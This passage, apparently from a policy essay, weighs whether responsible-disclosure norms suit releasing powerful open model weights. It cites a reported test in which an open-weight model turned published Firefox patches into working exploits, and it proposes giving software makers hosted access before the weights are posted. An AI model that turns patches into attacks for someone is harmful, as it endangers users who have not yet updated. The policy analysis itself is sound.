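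Under the norms for disclosing software flaws, the company could publish, but only after telling the people who can make repairs. The analogy is imperfect because the model can find new weaknesses in other people's products for as long as anyone runs it, so there is no single flaw to repair or maker to warn. Models can also help attackers exploit a flaw before users receive the repair. Mozilla sometimes publishes the code for a Firefox repair before the update reaches users, and Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six versions of the browser in a controlled test. Each attack cost about $1,000.

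Even so, of the six approaches, this one fits AI best, though it needs changes. The company could first offer the model as a hosted service to the makers of widely used software, let them use it to find and repair flaws in their products, and set a date for posting the weights. Before that date, it would run the model again on the updated products. If the model still found serious flaws easily, the company would have a reason to wait. That reason would be much weaker once another developer had posted an equally capable model, which might happen within four to seven months, based on the 2026 figures.
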